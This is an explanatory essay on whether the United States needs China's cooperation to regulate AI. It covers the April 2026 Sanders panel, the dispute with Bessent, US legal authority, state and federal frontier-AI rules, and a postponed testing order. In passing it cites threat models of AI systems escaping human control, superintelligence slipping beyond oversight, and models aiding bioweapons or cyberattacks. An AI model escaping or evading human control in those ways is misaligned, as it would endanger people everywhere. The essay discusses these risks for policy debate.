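# Does the United States need China's cooperation to regulate AI at home?

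## What is the question, and how did it become a dispute?

Many of the leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies are American or Chinese, and both governments write rules for the technology. In the United States, domestic AI regulation means binding rules that federal or state authorities impose on those who build, sell or use AI within their jurisdiction. In the last week of April 2026, a public dispute broke out over whether such rules require China's consent, advice or matching action. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, had invited two Chinese scientists to a panel on Capitol Hill about the dangers of AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected.

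### The panel and the reactions to it

The panel took place on the evening of Wednesday, 29 April 2026, and ran for about 75 minutes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Sanders hosted it under the title "The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation", according to Nonzero's *AI and the New McCarthyism*. His guests were Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal; Xue Lan, a professor of science and technology policy at Tsinghua University in Beijing; and Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Xue and Zeng joined online from China, where it was 7 a.m. on Thursday, 30 April. This probably explains why some accounts give the wrong date, including Pekingnology's *Bernie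 Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, which has the full transcript. Domino Theory's *Report Alleges Chinese Influence Behind the AI Data Center Pushback* wrongly places Xue and Zeng on stage beside Sanders.

Xue told the panel that international efforts on AI risk were fragmented. He blamed uncertainty about the risks, technology that develops faster than governance, and rivalry between the big AI countries. He proposed that people stop describing AI as a two-country race and look for "safe zones" of interest to both sides, where American, Chinese and other scientists could develop safety standards and protocols together. He also wanted the two countries to help poorer ones gain access to AI.

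Zeng was more worried about the technology itself. He had joined a public statement calling for a stop to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at every task, and he said nobody has scientific evidence of a practical way to keep it safe. He asked for scientists who speak independently of commercial interests, for concrete measures instead of more declarations of consensus, and for humans to keep AI out of decisions about nuclear weapons.

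Neither man asked for China to have a say in American law. When Sanders asked Xue what China does about AI risk, Xue described its rules and admitted that they have weaknesses. The closest thing to a proposal for Congress came from Tegmark, an American professor, who wanted AI companies to meet safety standards before they release a product, as drug makers, car makers and sandwich shops must.

Newsquawk's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent criticises Senator Sanders over AI regulations* (2026) dates Bessent's criticism to 27 April, two days before the panel met, so he could not have been responding to what was said there. In a post on X he accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI" and compared this to asking Hugo Chávez, the late president of Venezuela, for advice on the American economy. He also argued, as Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges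 cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* reported, that the real threat to AI safety was letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard. His first claim is about who may advise on American law. In the second, he concedes that rules outside America matter to Americans and demands that Washington write them.

Other critics cared more about who the guests were. Fox News pointed out that Xue chairs a national AI governance committee backed by China's science ministry, and that Zeng is a member. Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the network that he respected Sanders's concerns but thought them overstated. He considered child safety, the effects on communities and lost jobs fair questions to raise, but said Americans should not "partner with foreign adversaries like the Chinese Communist Party" in discussing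 them. Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, complained that Beijing had just blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI start-up Manus, and that Sanders was inviting the same government to take part. This side of the dispute depends largely on whether one sees Xue and Zeng as scholars or as voices of the Chinese state, and there are grounds for both descriptions.

Sanders's earlier proposals had also predisposed his opponents to object. In March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced a bill to halt the building of new AI data centers until Congress passed broader rules. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, called the halt "idiocy" because it would give China an advantage. To people who already held that view, a panel with Chinese guests looked like another step that would help China.

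The day after the panel, the Washington Post published an editorial headlined "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous". According to *人工智能安全亟待列入中美峰會議程*, a hostile commentary from the Hong Kong news agency 中評社, the editors called Sanders as naive as he had been during the Cold War and accused him of playing into Beijing's hands by obstructing American AI. They also wrote that the two academics had argued for involving the United Nations in creating guardrails. That overstates what the academics said. Xue had listed UN bodies among existing efforts that he found inadequate, and Zeng had recalled briefing the Security Council. Jack Butler, a columnist for the Wall Street Journal's opinion newsletter, was blunter in *Bernie the Dupe*. He asked whether America should collaborate with China on AI, answered "No", and added that the Soviet Union had often violated its arms agreements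 and complied only under credible American force.

Sanders gave his main reply before the panel began. He told reporters that if President Trump could sit down with President Xi Jinping, leading scientists from the two countries could too. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) quotes him as adding that competition does not rule out cooperation on safety. On 4 May he argued on social media that even a 10% chance of human destruction would justify doing everything possible to prevent it, and that this had nothing to do with competing against China. A week later, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks* asked Trump and Xi to have scientists share technical information and draw up "AI redlines" about dangerous behavior, to seek models that are safe and effective, and to make progress towards a treaty banning superintelligence.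 He cited as a precedent the nuclear arms control that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev negotiated.

Sanders did not claim in any of these replies that Congress must wait for Beijing. On 3 September he announced American legislation to permanently ban superintelligence and renewed his demand for a pause on advanced AI development, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported. Ten days later he urged Trump to negotiate both with Xi, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty*. He was therefore seeking American rules as well as a treaty, although critics accused him of letting foreigners write American rules.

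### Four meanings of "necessary"

A necessary condition is something without which one cannot reach an aim; having it may still not be enough. People who ask whether Chinese cooperation is "necessary" for AI regulation can have any of four aims in mind, and the quarrel over the panel ran them together:

- that an American rule be lawful;
- that it pass, meaning that legislators or regulators actually adopt it;
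- that it work, meaning that it makes the harm it targets smaller than it would otherwise be;
- that it be enough, meaning that it brings the whole risk down to a level Americans would accept.

Tegmark's suggestion makes a good test case. Suppose Congress required developers to test every frontier model before release and let a regulator block any that failed. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing software and answering medical questions, unlike a program that only reads X-rays. The test would look for dangerous abilities, such as giving a terrorist usable help with a biological weapon.

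Congress needs authority under the American constitution to impose the testing duty, but it doesn't need China's consent, either for the duty to be lawful or for the bill to pass. China would still come up in the debate. Sanders told the panel that AI companies oppose even child-protection bills by arguing that America would lose the race, and Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, has said that the way to beat China is to outrace it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". A legislator who believes this may vote for the testing duty only if Chinese developers face a similar one. A similar duty in China could therefore help the bill pass without being necessary, since other legislators may not accept the argument.

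Whether the duty would work depends on the harm. A good test can catch a fault that would lead an American company's chatbot to push a lonely teenager towards suicide, as in one case that Tegmark described, whatever China does. Help with biological weapons is harder to prevent, because the person seeking it does not care where the model comes from. Preventing it depends largely on what happens with open-weight models. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers, set during training, that determine what it produces. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers, so that they can refuse a user, repair a fault or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone can download, run and alter the model, and the developer has no practical way to recall it. If a Chinese company published an open-weight model as capable as one that the American regulator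 had blocked, a terrorist would use that instead.

The American test would still have gained time. How much depends on the lead, which is the number of months by which the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones on a stated measure. If the best American model reached a certain score on a biology exam in January and the best Chinese model reached it in July, the lead on that exam was six months. On a programming exam it might be three, so a lead means little unless the measure is named. The lead also changes over time. *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a Washington Post article of July 2026 that explored how Chinese models were narrowing the gap. If the test blocked a model when the lead was six months, that ability could stay out of circulation for roughly six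 months, provided that nobody else got there first.

The case for acting alone is weakest on whether a duty to test AI systems before release would be enough. A system that a Chinese company builds and runs in China doesn't come before the American regulator unless the company offers it in the United States. It could still cause harm in America, and American pre-release tests do nothing about that cross-border risk. The extreme case is the loss of control over superintelligence that Tegmark and Krueger fear, since on their account it would not matter which country's laboratory built it first. Someone in China would have to act to reduce that part of the risk, but this would not require an agreement with Washington, because Chinese authorities could require tests for their own reasons.

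Much of the exchange between Bessent and Sanders looks different once the four aims are separated. Both men could be right, because Bessent's complaint about foreign nationals is about who makes American law, while Sanders is warning that American law might not be enough, however good it is.

### Five levels of cooperation

"Cooperation" is as loose a word as "necessary". It covers at least five steps, each of which commits the two countries to more than the one before:

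1. **Hearing foreign experts.** Legislators or officials listen to specialists from the other country, as Sanders did. Nobody promises anything.
2. **Government dialogue.** Officials of the two states discuss risks and exchange views. Either side can walk away.
3. **Incident notification.** Each government undertakes to tell the other about serious AI accidents or attacks. It must share facts, but it can leave its own rules as they are.
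4. **Matching national rules.** Each country adopts similar rules under its own law, for instance a duty to test before release. Each enforces its own version and can repeal it.
5. **A binding verified agreement.** Both accept obligations under a treaty, along with verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping the agreement.

Sanders's requests of 11 May range from scientists comparing notes to a treaty. The standards that Xue wanted scientists to develop together would become matching national rules only if both governments wrote them into law. In April, Bessent attacked the idea of scientists comparing notes, but in May he was defending a more demanding form of cooperation. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that Bessent said at the Beijing summit that the two delegations were discussing guardrails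 and would set up a protocol of best practices to keep the most powerful models from non-state actors.

Sanders later treated government talks as proof that he had been right, writing "Better late than never" in a post that Webull reproduced. The talks do show that the administration eventually chose to talk, but they are little evidence that a treaty, which is what he most wants, is achievable. Chang Jun Yan, a military scholar in Singapore, told the BBC in September that a deal between Washington and Beijing on AI would be "next to impossible". Even if he is right, the panel could still have been worth holding.

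### Three positions

One view is that the United States needs no Chinese input, because Americans make their own law through their own institutions and a rival that hopes to displace the United States should have no part in that. Bessent's post of 27 April, Sobolik's comment and Butler's "No" all express this view.

Sanders and Xue hold that the United States and China need to talk about AI safety, even while they compete in other areas, because they share the risks. An AI system that escapes human control, or that helps someone start an epidemic, would endanger people in every country, no matter where it came from.

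On the third view, cooperation is possible, but China will keep an agreement only if it gains by keeping it or would lose by breaking it, so Washington should negotiate while it is ahead and has something to withhold. Bessent took this position in May. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*, he did not think the two countries would be having the same discussions if China were as far ahead as America was.

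Some people do not fit just one of these positions. Bessent took two of them, a few weeks apart. Tegmark wants dialogue, but for a reason that a hard-headed strategist could accept. He told the panel that Reagan and Gorbachev did not deeply trust each other but shared an interest in avoiding a nuclear war.

You can't tell from a person's view of China how much AI regulation they want. Sanders wants a great deal of regulation and also wants dialogue with China. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that promotes AI safety to conservative audiences, calls the Chinese Communist Party an adversary and told Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* that the American government must talk to China "from a position of strength". Two Republican senators, Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, have introduced legislation to restrict AI in fields such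 as medicine and banking, which the United States can do without a foreign partner. People who want few rules also disagree about China. Some reject Chinese involvement outright, while Bessent, who worries about stifling innovation, has defended talks with Beijing. Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can't and won't stop AI development, and that's good*, an op-ed in favor of American leadership, gives the plainest version of the argument from strength, which is that safety standards follow power and a country that gives up its lead loses leverage, the ability to change another state's choice by granting or withholding something it wants.

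Some people also doubt that there is a race with China, which much of this dispute assumes. The legal scholars Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the contest with China is not a race and would not be worth running if it were. The position of Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is harder to classify. In September he called for the industry to slow down in certain ways, and then told CBS News that the "toughest aspect of our situation" was what to do if China would not honor such a slowdown.

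## Does the United States need China's consent or advice to regulate AI?

American authorities can legally regulate AI without China's consent, and they already do. Lawfulness is the easiest to settle of the four things people can mean by "necessary". Whether American authorities should listen to Chinese advice is a harder question, because the best argument against it concerns influence rather than legal power.

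### Who has the power to regulate

Congress gets most of its power over business from the Commerce Clause, the passage in the Constitution that lets it regulate trade with foreign nations and among the states. A company that trains a model in California and sells it to customers in all fifty states is engaged in such trade. Congress can regulate that company by passing a bill in both houses, which becomes law if the president signs it or Congress overrides his veto. Congress doesn't have to wait for a treaty, which the president negotiates with another country and two thirds of the senators present must approve.

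A treaty can occasionally give Congress power it otherwise lacks. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld a law protecting migratory birds because it carried out a treaty with Britain. Two lower courts had struck down an earlier bird law passed without a treaty. But courts now read the Commerce Clause far more broadly than they did in 1920, so Congress wouldn't need a treaty to regulate commercial AI systems.

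The president can do less without Congress. He can direct federal agencies and decide what they buy, but he generally needs a statute to compel a private company. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman could not seize steel mills without one. In October 2023, Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make developers of the most powerful AI models report their safety tests to the government. Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Neither decision required a foreign government's agreement.

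States have a general power to protect their residents' health and safety that doesn't come from Congress. But federal law can override state law, which lawyers call preemption, and states may not discriminate against commerce from other states. They also may not make treaties or run their own foreign policy. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalized companies for doing business with Burma, because it interfered with federal sanctions. A state AI law that depended on China's actions would therefore probably be easier to challenge than one that didn't involve China.

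### What the existing rules require

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a rough proxy for how capable the model will be. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for finding and limiting catastrophic risks, and disclose what they found when they release a new frontier model. All covered developers must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and may not punish employees who report safety concerns. No official has to approve a model before its release.

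All of these duties depend on the size of the model, the size of the company and what happens at the company. The definitions don't mention nationality, so a Chinese developer that met the thresholds and did business in California would have the same duties as an American one. The closest thing to a foreign element is the requirement that large developers explain how they take account of national and international standards. China helps write some international standards, and the safety protocols that Xue Lan wanted scientists to develop together could one day become international standards too. Even then, each company would decide how to use them and answer to California for its decision.

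New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to make it similar to California's law. Like that law, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but it gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. A new office inside the state's financial regulator will oversee them. As in California, the thresholds are based on the developer and the model, and none of the duties depends on another country acting first.

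Illinois has its own frontier safety law, SB 315. The office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, grouped it with the other two laws in a document about her plan for federal rules. The document said that standards for transparency, auditing and whistleblower protection belong at the federal level. An Illinois regulator can enforce such duties whatever China does.

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 is weaker than any of these laws. It set up a voluntary process for developers to submit new frontier models to federal agencies for review before release, with an emphasis on cybersecurity. Each review needs the cooperation of an American company and an American agency. If the company refuses, the order gives the government no new way to make it comply, and a promise from Beijing wouldn't change that.

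So far, Americans have been the ones stopping or weakening American AI rules. In Utah, Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed a bill that called for public safety plans, incident reports and a right for whistleblowers to sue. A state House committee approved it without dissent. The White House then wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it considered the bill "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law with a milder one in May 2026, while Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original.

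The administration has also tried to override state laws without Congress. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws, and cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would displace conflicting state laws like Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, replied that neither the president nor the FTC has that power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC's claim about the president is well supported, since an executive order is not a statute. Its claim about agencies is too broad, because a regulation can override state law if Congress gave the agency authority to issue it. But a policy statement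 has much less legal force than a regulation.

### Federal legislation in December 2026

Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law when Keith (2026) wrote *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, a report on a conference held on 1 December. The most developed proposal is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released on 4 June.

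The draft resembles the Californian law but goes further. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish plans for handling catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in property damage, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The risk would have to come from a model that helped someone build a weapon of mass destruction, conducted a cyberattack or acted harmfully without meaningful human oversight. Licensed independent auditors would check the developers every six months, with full access to records, staff and systems, and fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In return, the draft would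 bar states for three years from regulating how companies build models, though states could still regulate how people use them.

The draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees if filed as a single bill, so its drafters split it up. The parts on research and technology cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. It would make developers above the 10^26 threshold publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December.

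Preemption has been the hardest part. The original FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. California's and New York's laws consist largely of risk transparency and incident reporting, so the bill would reach most of what they cover. Companies want this because they would rather follow one rule than fifty. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, though Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. Opponents of preemption won in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. Fiefia told the December conference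 that even three years "is a lifetime in AI".

On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill. Under what she calls floor preemption, federal law would set a minimum and states could keep any law that protects people more. The bill would also expand incident reporting and add audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), citing Politico, report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

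In the midterm elections on 3 November, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, making both chambers friendlier to binding AI rules. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. They will still need Republican support, because most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster and Trump can veto what passes. Democrats also have to settle their own disagreements. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special AI panel that would take over part of their work.

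China is mainly a target in the December agenda. Members of both parties want to use the annual defense bill to tighten limits on selling advanced chips to Chinese buyers. According to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026), the Commerce Department has also required licenses since 19 November for some chip shipments to overseas data centers that serve companies headquartered in China. US policymakers do not treat China's consent as necessary, even for these rules about China.

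### The sovereignty argument at its strongest

Xue and Zeng Yi were not acquiring legal power, so Bessent's complaint about foreign nationals is easy to dismiss if he meant that they were. But a better argument, which doesn't need that claim, can be built from what he, Sobolik and other critics said. It has three premises.

1. **Accountability.** The people who shape rules for Americans should answer to Americans. Voters can remove a senator who follows bad advice, but a professor in Beijing loses nothing in America if his advice turns out badly.
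2. **Conflict of interest.** Experts with positions in the Chinese state system have reasons to be less than candid. Zeng has told Time magazine that he is "highly involved in policymaking" through national committees, as Fox News noted, and Xue helped to establish a national AI safety body. Even a sincere scholar in that position may find it hard to criticize his government in public, and China would gain if American developers slowed down while its own did not.
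3. **Global standards.** The country whose rules others adopt gains markets for its companies and influence over what AI products do. China requires providers of generative AI to "uphold core socialist values", so a standard written with Beijing could spread censorship along with safety.

The critic concludes from these premises that an invitation to Capitol Hill gives status and influence to a rival, and that America gets little in return. This argument does not assume that Xue or Zeng is dishonest. Butler expressed the underlying fear most directly when he wrote that the scariest future he could think of was one in which a totalitarian adversary shaped AI.

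The Washington Post's editorial, as 中評社 paraphrased it, opened more personally, saying that Sanders had hardly ever met an American adversary he thought he couldn't work with to advance his own agenda. That may be a fair criticism of his record, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether the two scientists were right.

### How well the premises hold up

The accountability premise is sound, but it doesn't rule out foreign witnesses, because hearing someone cedes no authority. The audience on 29 April consisted largely of congressional staff and progressive activists, according to Responsible Statecraft, and the event didn't change their powers. Congress already hears from foreigners on this subject. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, testified about AI to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023. When federal agencies write regulations, they normally have to take comments from any interested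 person, American or not. Under World Trade Organization rules, the United States has also promised to consider comments from other members, including China, on many draft technical rules for goods, but commenters have no veto in either process. Even the treaty that Sanders wants would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and probably a statute to give it effect at home.

Influence is a more reasonable worry than authority. A persuasive guest can change which dangers legislators think about, and this won't appear in any voting record. But American lobbyists do the same every week, and Congress deals with it by hearing their opponents too. It could have invited a critic of the Chinese government to answer Xue.

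The conflict of interest should make legislators more skeptical of a statement, especially if they can't check it. Zeng told the panel that ten Chinese ministries had jointly issued rules on humanlike AI services, partly to stop such services from forming close relationships with children. A Senate aide can look up the rules and have them translated. Xue's assurance that the Chinese system supports AI development "in a balanced way" deserves more suspicion, because outsiders can't easily see how officials enforce the rules and he has strong reasons to describe the system favorably.

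Zeng also suggested that a provably 100% safe AI may be impossible, citing Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing, who proved that there are limits to what formal systems and computers can settle. This mathematical argument is weaker than it sounds. Turing's result rules out a general method that works for every possible program, but engineers can still prove particular properties of particular programs. Anyone trained in logic can spot this gap without knowing Zeng's motives or where he works.

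A legislator can also ask whom the advice would help. The two scientists asked for common standards and, in Zeng's case, for a stop to superintelligence everywhere. Sobolik's suspicion would look well founded if they had urged America alone to stop building data centers. A critic may still make the good objection that a worldwide stop would set back the leading country more than the one behind it, and a senator could have raised this with the scientists.

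The most troubling evidence for the critics is in Rosen's *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* (2026). It cites a report in which OpenAI said that users originating in China had used its models to run apparent covert influence operations. One group produced social media comments and images blaming data centers for higher electricity bills. Another attacked American tariffs. Rosen thinks this makes Sanders's panel look worse, but Xue was a named professor on an announced program, not a covert account. People could look up his affiliations before he spoke, and Fox News did. OpenAI also found no evidence that the operation had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity. OpenAI is an interested party too, since it needs data centers. Rosen reasonably treats its findings as evidence despite that interest, and Congress could treat what Xue says the same way.

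The premise about global standards is plausible, but who sets the global standard is a separate question from whether America should have a domestic one. If anything, Bessent's worry is a reason to legislate, because other countries can't copy an American law that doesn't exist. Trahan made this argument for the June draft, saying that it "positions the United States to set the global standard on AI". The op-ed in the Washington Examiner argues instead that power determines who sets standards, so America should keep its lead and the rules will come later.

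Europe's privacy law is a partial counterexample. The European Union doesn't lead the world in digital technology, yet China's 2021 privacy law borrows heavily from the European regulation of 2018. The EU does have the power of a huge market, but so does America. China's case also shows that a government can learn from a foreign law while keeping control of its own rules.

### Learning from Chinese law without negotiating

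Brookings' *The US and its allies should engage with China on AI law* (October 2023) recommends that America, in turn, learn from China's AI regulation. China had adopted binding rules for generative AI a few months earlier. Western governments were still deciding what to do and could study the results.

Licensing is one of its examples. Some American companies wanted the government to license AI developers, and opponents feared that this would protect big companies from new competitors. China's internet regulator had by then authorized five companies to offer generative AI to the public, and three of them were start-ups. Five companies are too few to prove much, but they are some evidence that licensing needn't shut out newcomers. The regulator had also weakened its rules in two ways after the first draft. The draft required companies to ensure that their training data was accurate, but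 the final version only required effective measures to improve accuracy. The final version also dropped research and development and covered only services offered to the public.

That second retreat is a useful warning for Americans. A regulator that looks only at public services may learn little about what a developer does with a powerful model before release. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would cover that stage by requiring developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using a model internally. So a legislator who studies the Chinese rules might want to do the opposite. China's system also exists partly to control speech, and Americans could not and should not copy that part.

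Brookings urged Western regulators to talk to the Chinese officials who made these choices, because only those officials can say why they made them. It acknowledged that such talks could lend respectability to Chinese censorship, and that the internet regulator is partly a Communist Party body. To offset the bias, it suggested including other Chinese institutions and experts, such as Xue's institute at Tsinghua University. But it also said that governments "need not and should not move immediately to an international governance mechanism". Such talks are the lowest level of cooperation, or at most the one above it, and they leave every decision about American law to Americans. Chinese advice can improve an American rule, but it isn't necessary, since American legislators can read the published Chinese rules and hire people who know the system.

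### If Beijing has no say, is it a reason to wait?

The sovereignty argument creates a difficulty for some of the people who use it, because it would be odd to insist that no foreigner may influence American law but let China's behavior decide whether the United States regulates AI. On 23 June, two months after his post about foreign nationals, Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026). Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, says he hears the same fear raised as an objection to safety rules. But if American rules need nothing from China, what China does is a weaker reason to postpone them.

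Someone can consistently believe that the United States doesn't need China's permission to regulate AI and that regulating without China could have consequences. A bakery doesn't need its competitor's consent to raise prices, but it would be foolish to ignore what the competitor charges. Similarly, Congress can be free to regulate and still decide that a certain rule would hurt America too much while China has no equivalent.

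But it does commit them to two things. One is finding out what China does, including what its rules require and whether officials enforce them. Chinese experts are an obvious source, though a biased one, which makes it harder to object to hearing from them at all. American specialists and intelligence agencies could do some of this work, but they would read and question many of the same people.

The other is to make the case rule by rule. Max Tegmark, who talked at the panel about chatbots harming young people, said it made "absolutely no sense" to "legalize this kind of evil for profit because China", Axios reported. Sobolik, who opposed the panel, also counts child safety among the questions Americans should be asking. Anyone who wants to delay a child-safety rule because of China has to explain how the rule would help Chinese developers, and I can't see an easy way to do that. The same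 goes for incident reports and outside audits, though not for a long halt to training. Saxena quotes no estimate of how far reports and audits would set the United States back in the race, and Liccardo told him that disclosure, transparency and third-party auditing already had support from large developers as well as safety advocates.

Liccardo draws the opposite conclusion from the China objection. He plans a bill that would let American AI labs, universities and think tanks work with Chinese counterparts on safety metrics, testing protocols and verification methods. Congress would set the terms of that cooperation by statute and could repeal them.

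Those who want American AI rules to wait for Chinese ones could write that condition into law. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court upheld a tariff act that let the president end duty-free imports of goods such as sugar and coffee from countries that treated American products unfairly. Congress could similarly pass a testing requirement that takes effect once the president finds that China has adopted one. This would probably be lawful, but it would let Beijing decide when the American rule began, giving it much more influence than Xue and Zeng had by video link.

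## Would regulating alone cost the United States its lead?

Anyone who wants American AI rules to wait for Chinese ones is relying on the prediction that a country that regulates alone will fall behind. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, made this prediction in September 2026, when he warned that "we will lose the race to China" if Congress held an emergency session to regulate AI. *The Blind Leading the Sighted*, a Savage Minds essay attacking him, quotes the remark.

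Technology executives have made this argument for years. *Regulate or Compete?*, a Navigating AI Risks newsletter post written when China's rules on generative AI were still a draft, collects examples. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, told a congressional hearing on privacy that American companies had to be able to innovate in areas like facial recognition or they would fall behind Chinese competitors. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, wanted to wait until something bad happened before regulating AI, saying that "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation."

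### The argument from competition

A safety rule takes money and staff away from development, or makes a company wait before it can sell a product. If Chinese developers don't face the same burden, they close part of the gap, and if the gap is small, they may overtake American developers. People who make this argument also believe that coming second would be worse than the harm the rule prevents. Trump's version is that "whoever wins AI wins". If he is right, even a small chance of losing could outweigh a large gain in safety.

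Trump and his advisers have a related worry, according to NPR White House correspondent Emily Feng in *With AI, what's more important for the U.S. — winning or safety?* (Kelly and Feng, 2026). They fear that the United States would restrain itself, while China would promise to do the same, then break the promise and use the time to get ahead. Feng added that people disagree about whether China could build the most powerful models first, and whether it would even want to build one that might turn on humanity. She also saw a tension in the policy, since the White House has approved sales of advanced chips to China.

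The fear that China would break its promises is a reason to be careful about agreements. It is a weaker reason to oppose a rule that the United States adopts for its own reasons, because such a rule doesn't rely on a Chinese promise. The case for that kind of rule depends on how much it burdens American developers, how much Chinese rules burden their Chinese rivals, and how long the American lead is.

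### The testing order of May and June 2026

The argument had its clearest effect on policy in May 2026. The White House had drafted an executive order under which AI companies would voluntarily show the government their frontier models before public release. Federal agencies would look for dangerous abilities and weaknesses, and help put defenses in place before hackers could exploit them. Officials were worried about Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit security flaws in software. Companies would share their models 14 to 90 days before release, according to New York Times reporting cited in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026).

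Trump postponed signing the executive order on AI a few hours before the ceremony planned for 21 May. He told reporters that America was leading China and everybody else, and that he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead". He also said that the order "could have been a blocker" (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*, Associated Press).

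David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to Trump, seems to have done the most to change Trump's mind. Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump* relays the Washington Post's account of the dispute. Sacks and several technology executives said that a voluntary review would become compulsory in practice, because no company would dare release a model without clearance. Sacks also feared that reviews would delay small updates to existing models, and that a future president could use the system against the industry. Officials replied that the order didn't cover minor updates and that a future president wouldn't be bound by it anyway.

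The officials were right about future presidents, who can write their own orders. But Sacks could answer that it is easier to tighten a working review system than to build one from nothing. His point about voluntary rules is also fair, since a company that wants federal contracts has reasons to do what the government asks.

Other accounts suggest that Trump did not act only to protect the lead. Musk wrote on X that he had spoken to Trump after the decision and didn't know what was in the order. Exame's *O que explica Trump adiar ordem executiva sobre escrutínio de novas IAs* (2026) reports that four people told Politico the absence of leading executives from the ceremony also contributed to the decision. The industry disagreed about the draft. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* reports that OpenAI's lobbyist Chris Lehane broadly supported it, while other companies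 wanted a window of 14 days.

Scott Bessent, who had objected to the Sanders panel a few weeks earlier, lost this time to the competitiveness argument. He and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, were caught off guard by the cancellation and unhappy about it, according to Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI*. Bessent worried that AI-led cyberattacks could severely disrupt the banking system, so he wanted an American safety check that required nothing from China.

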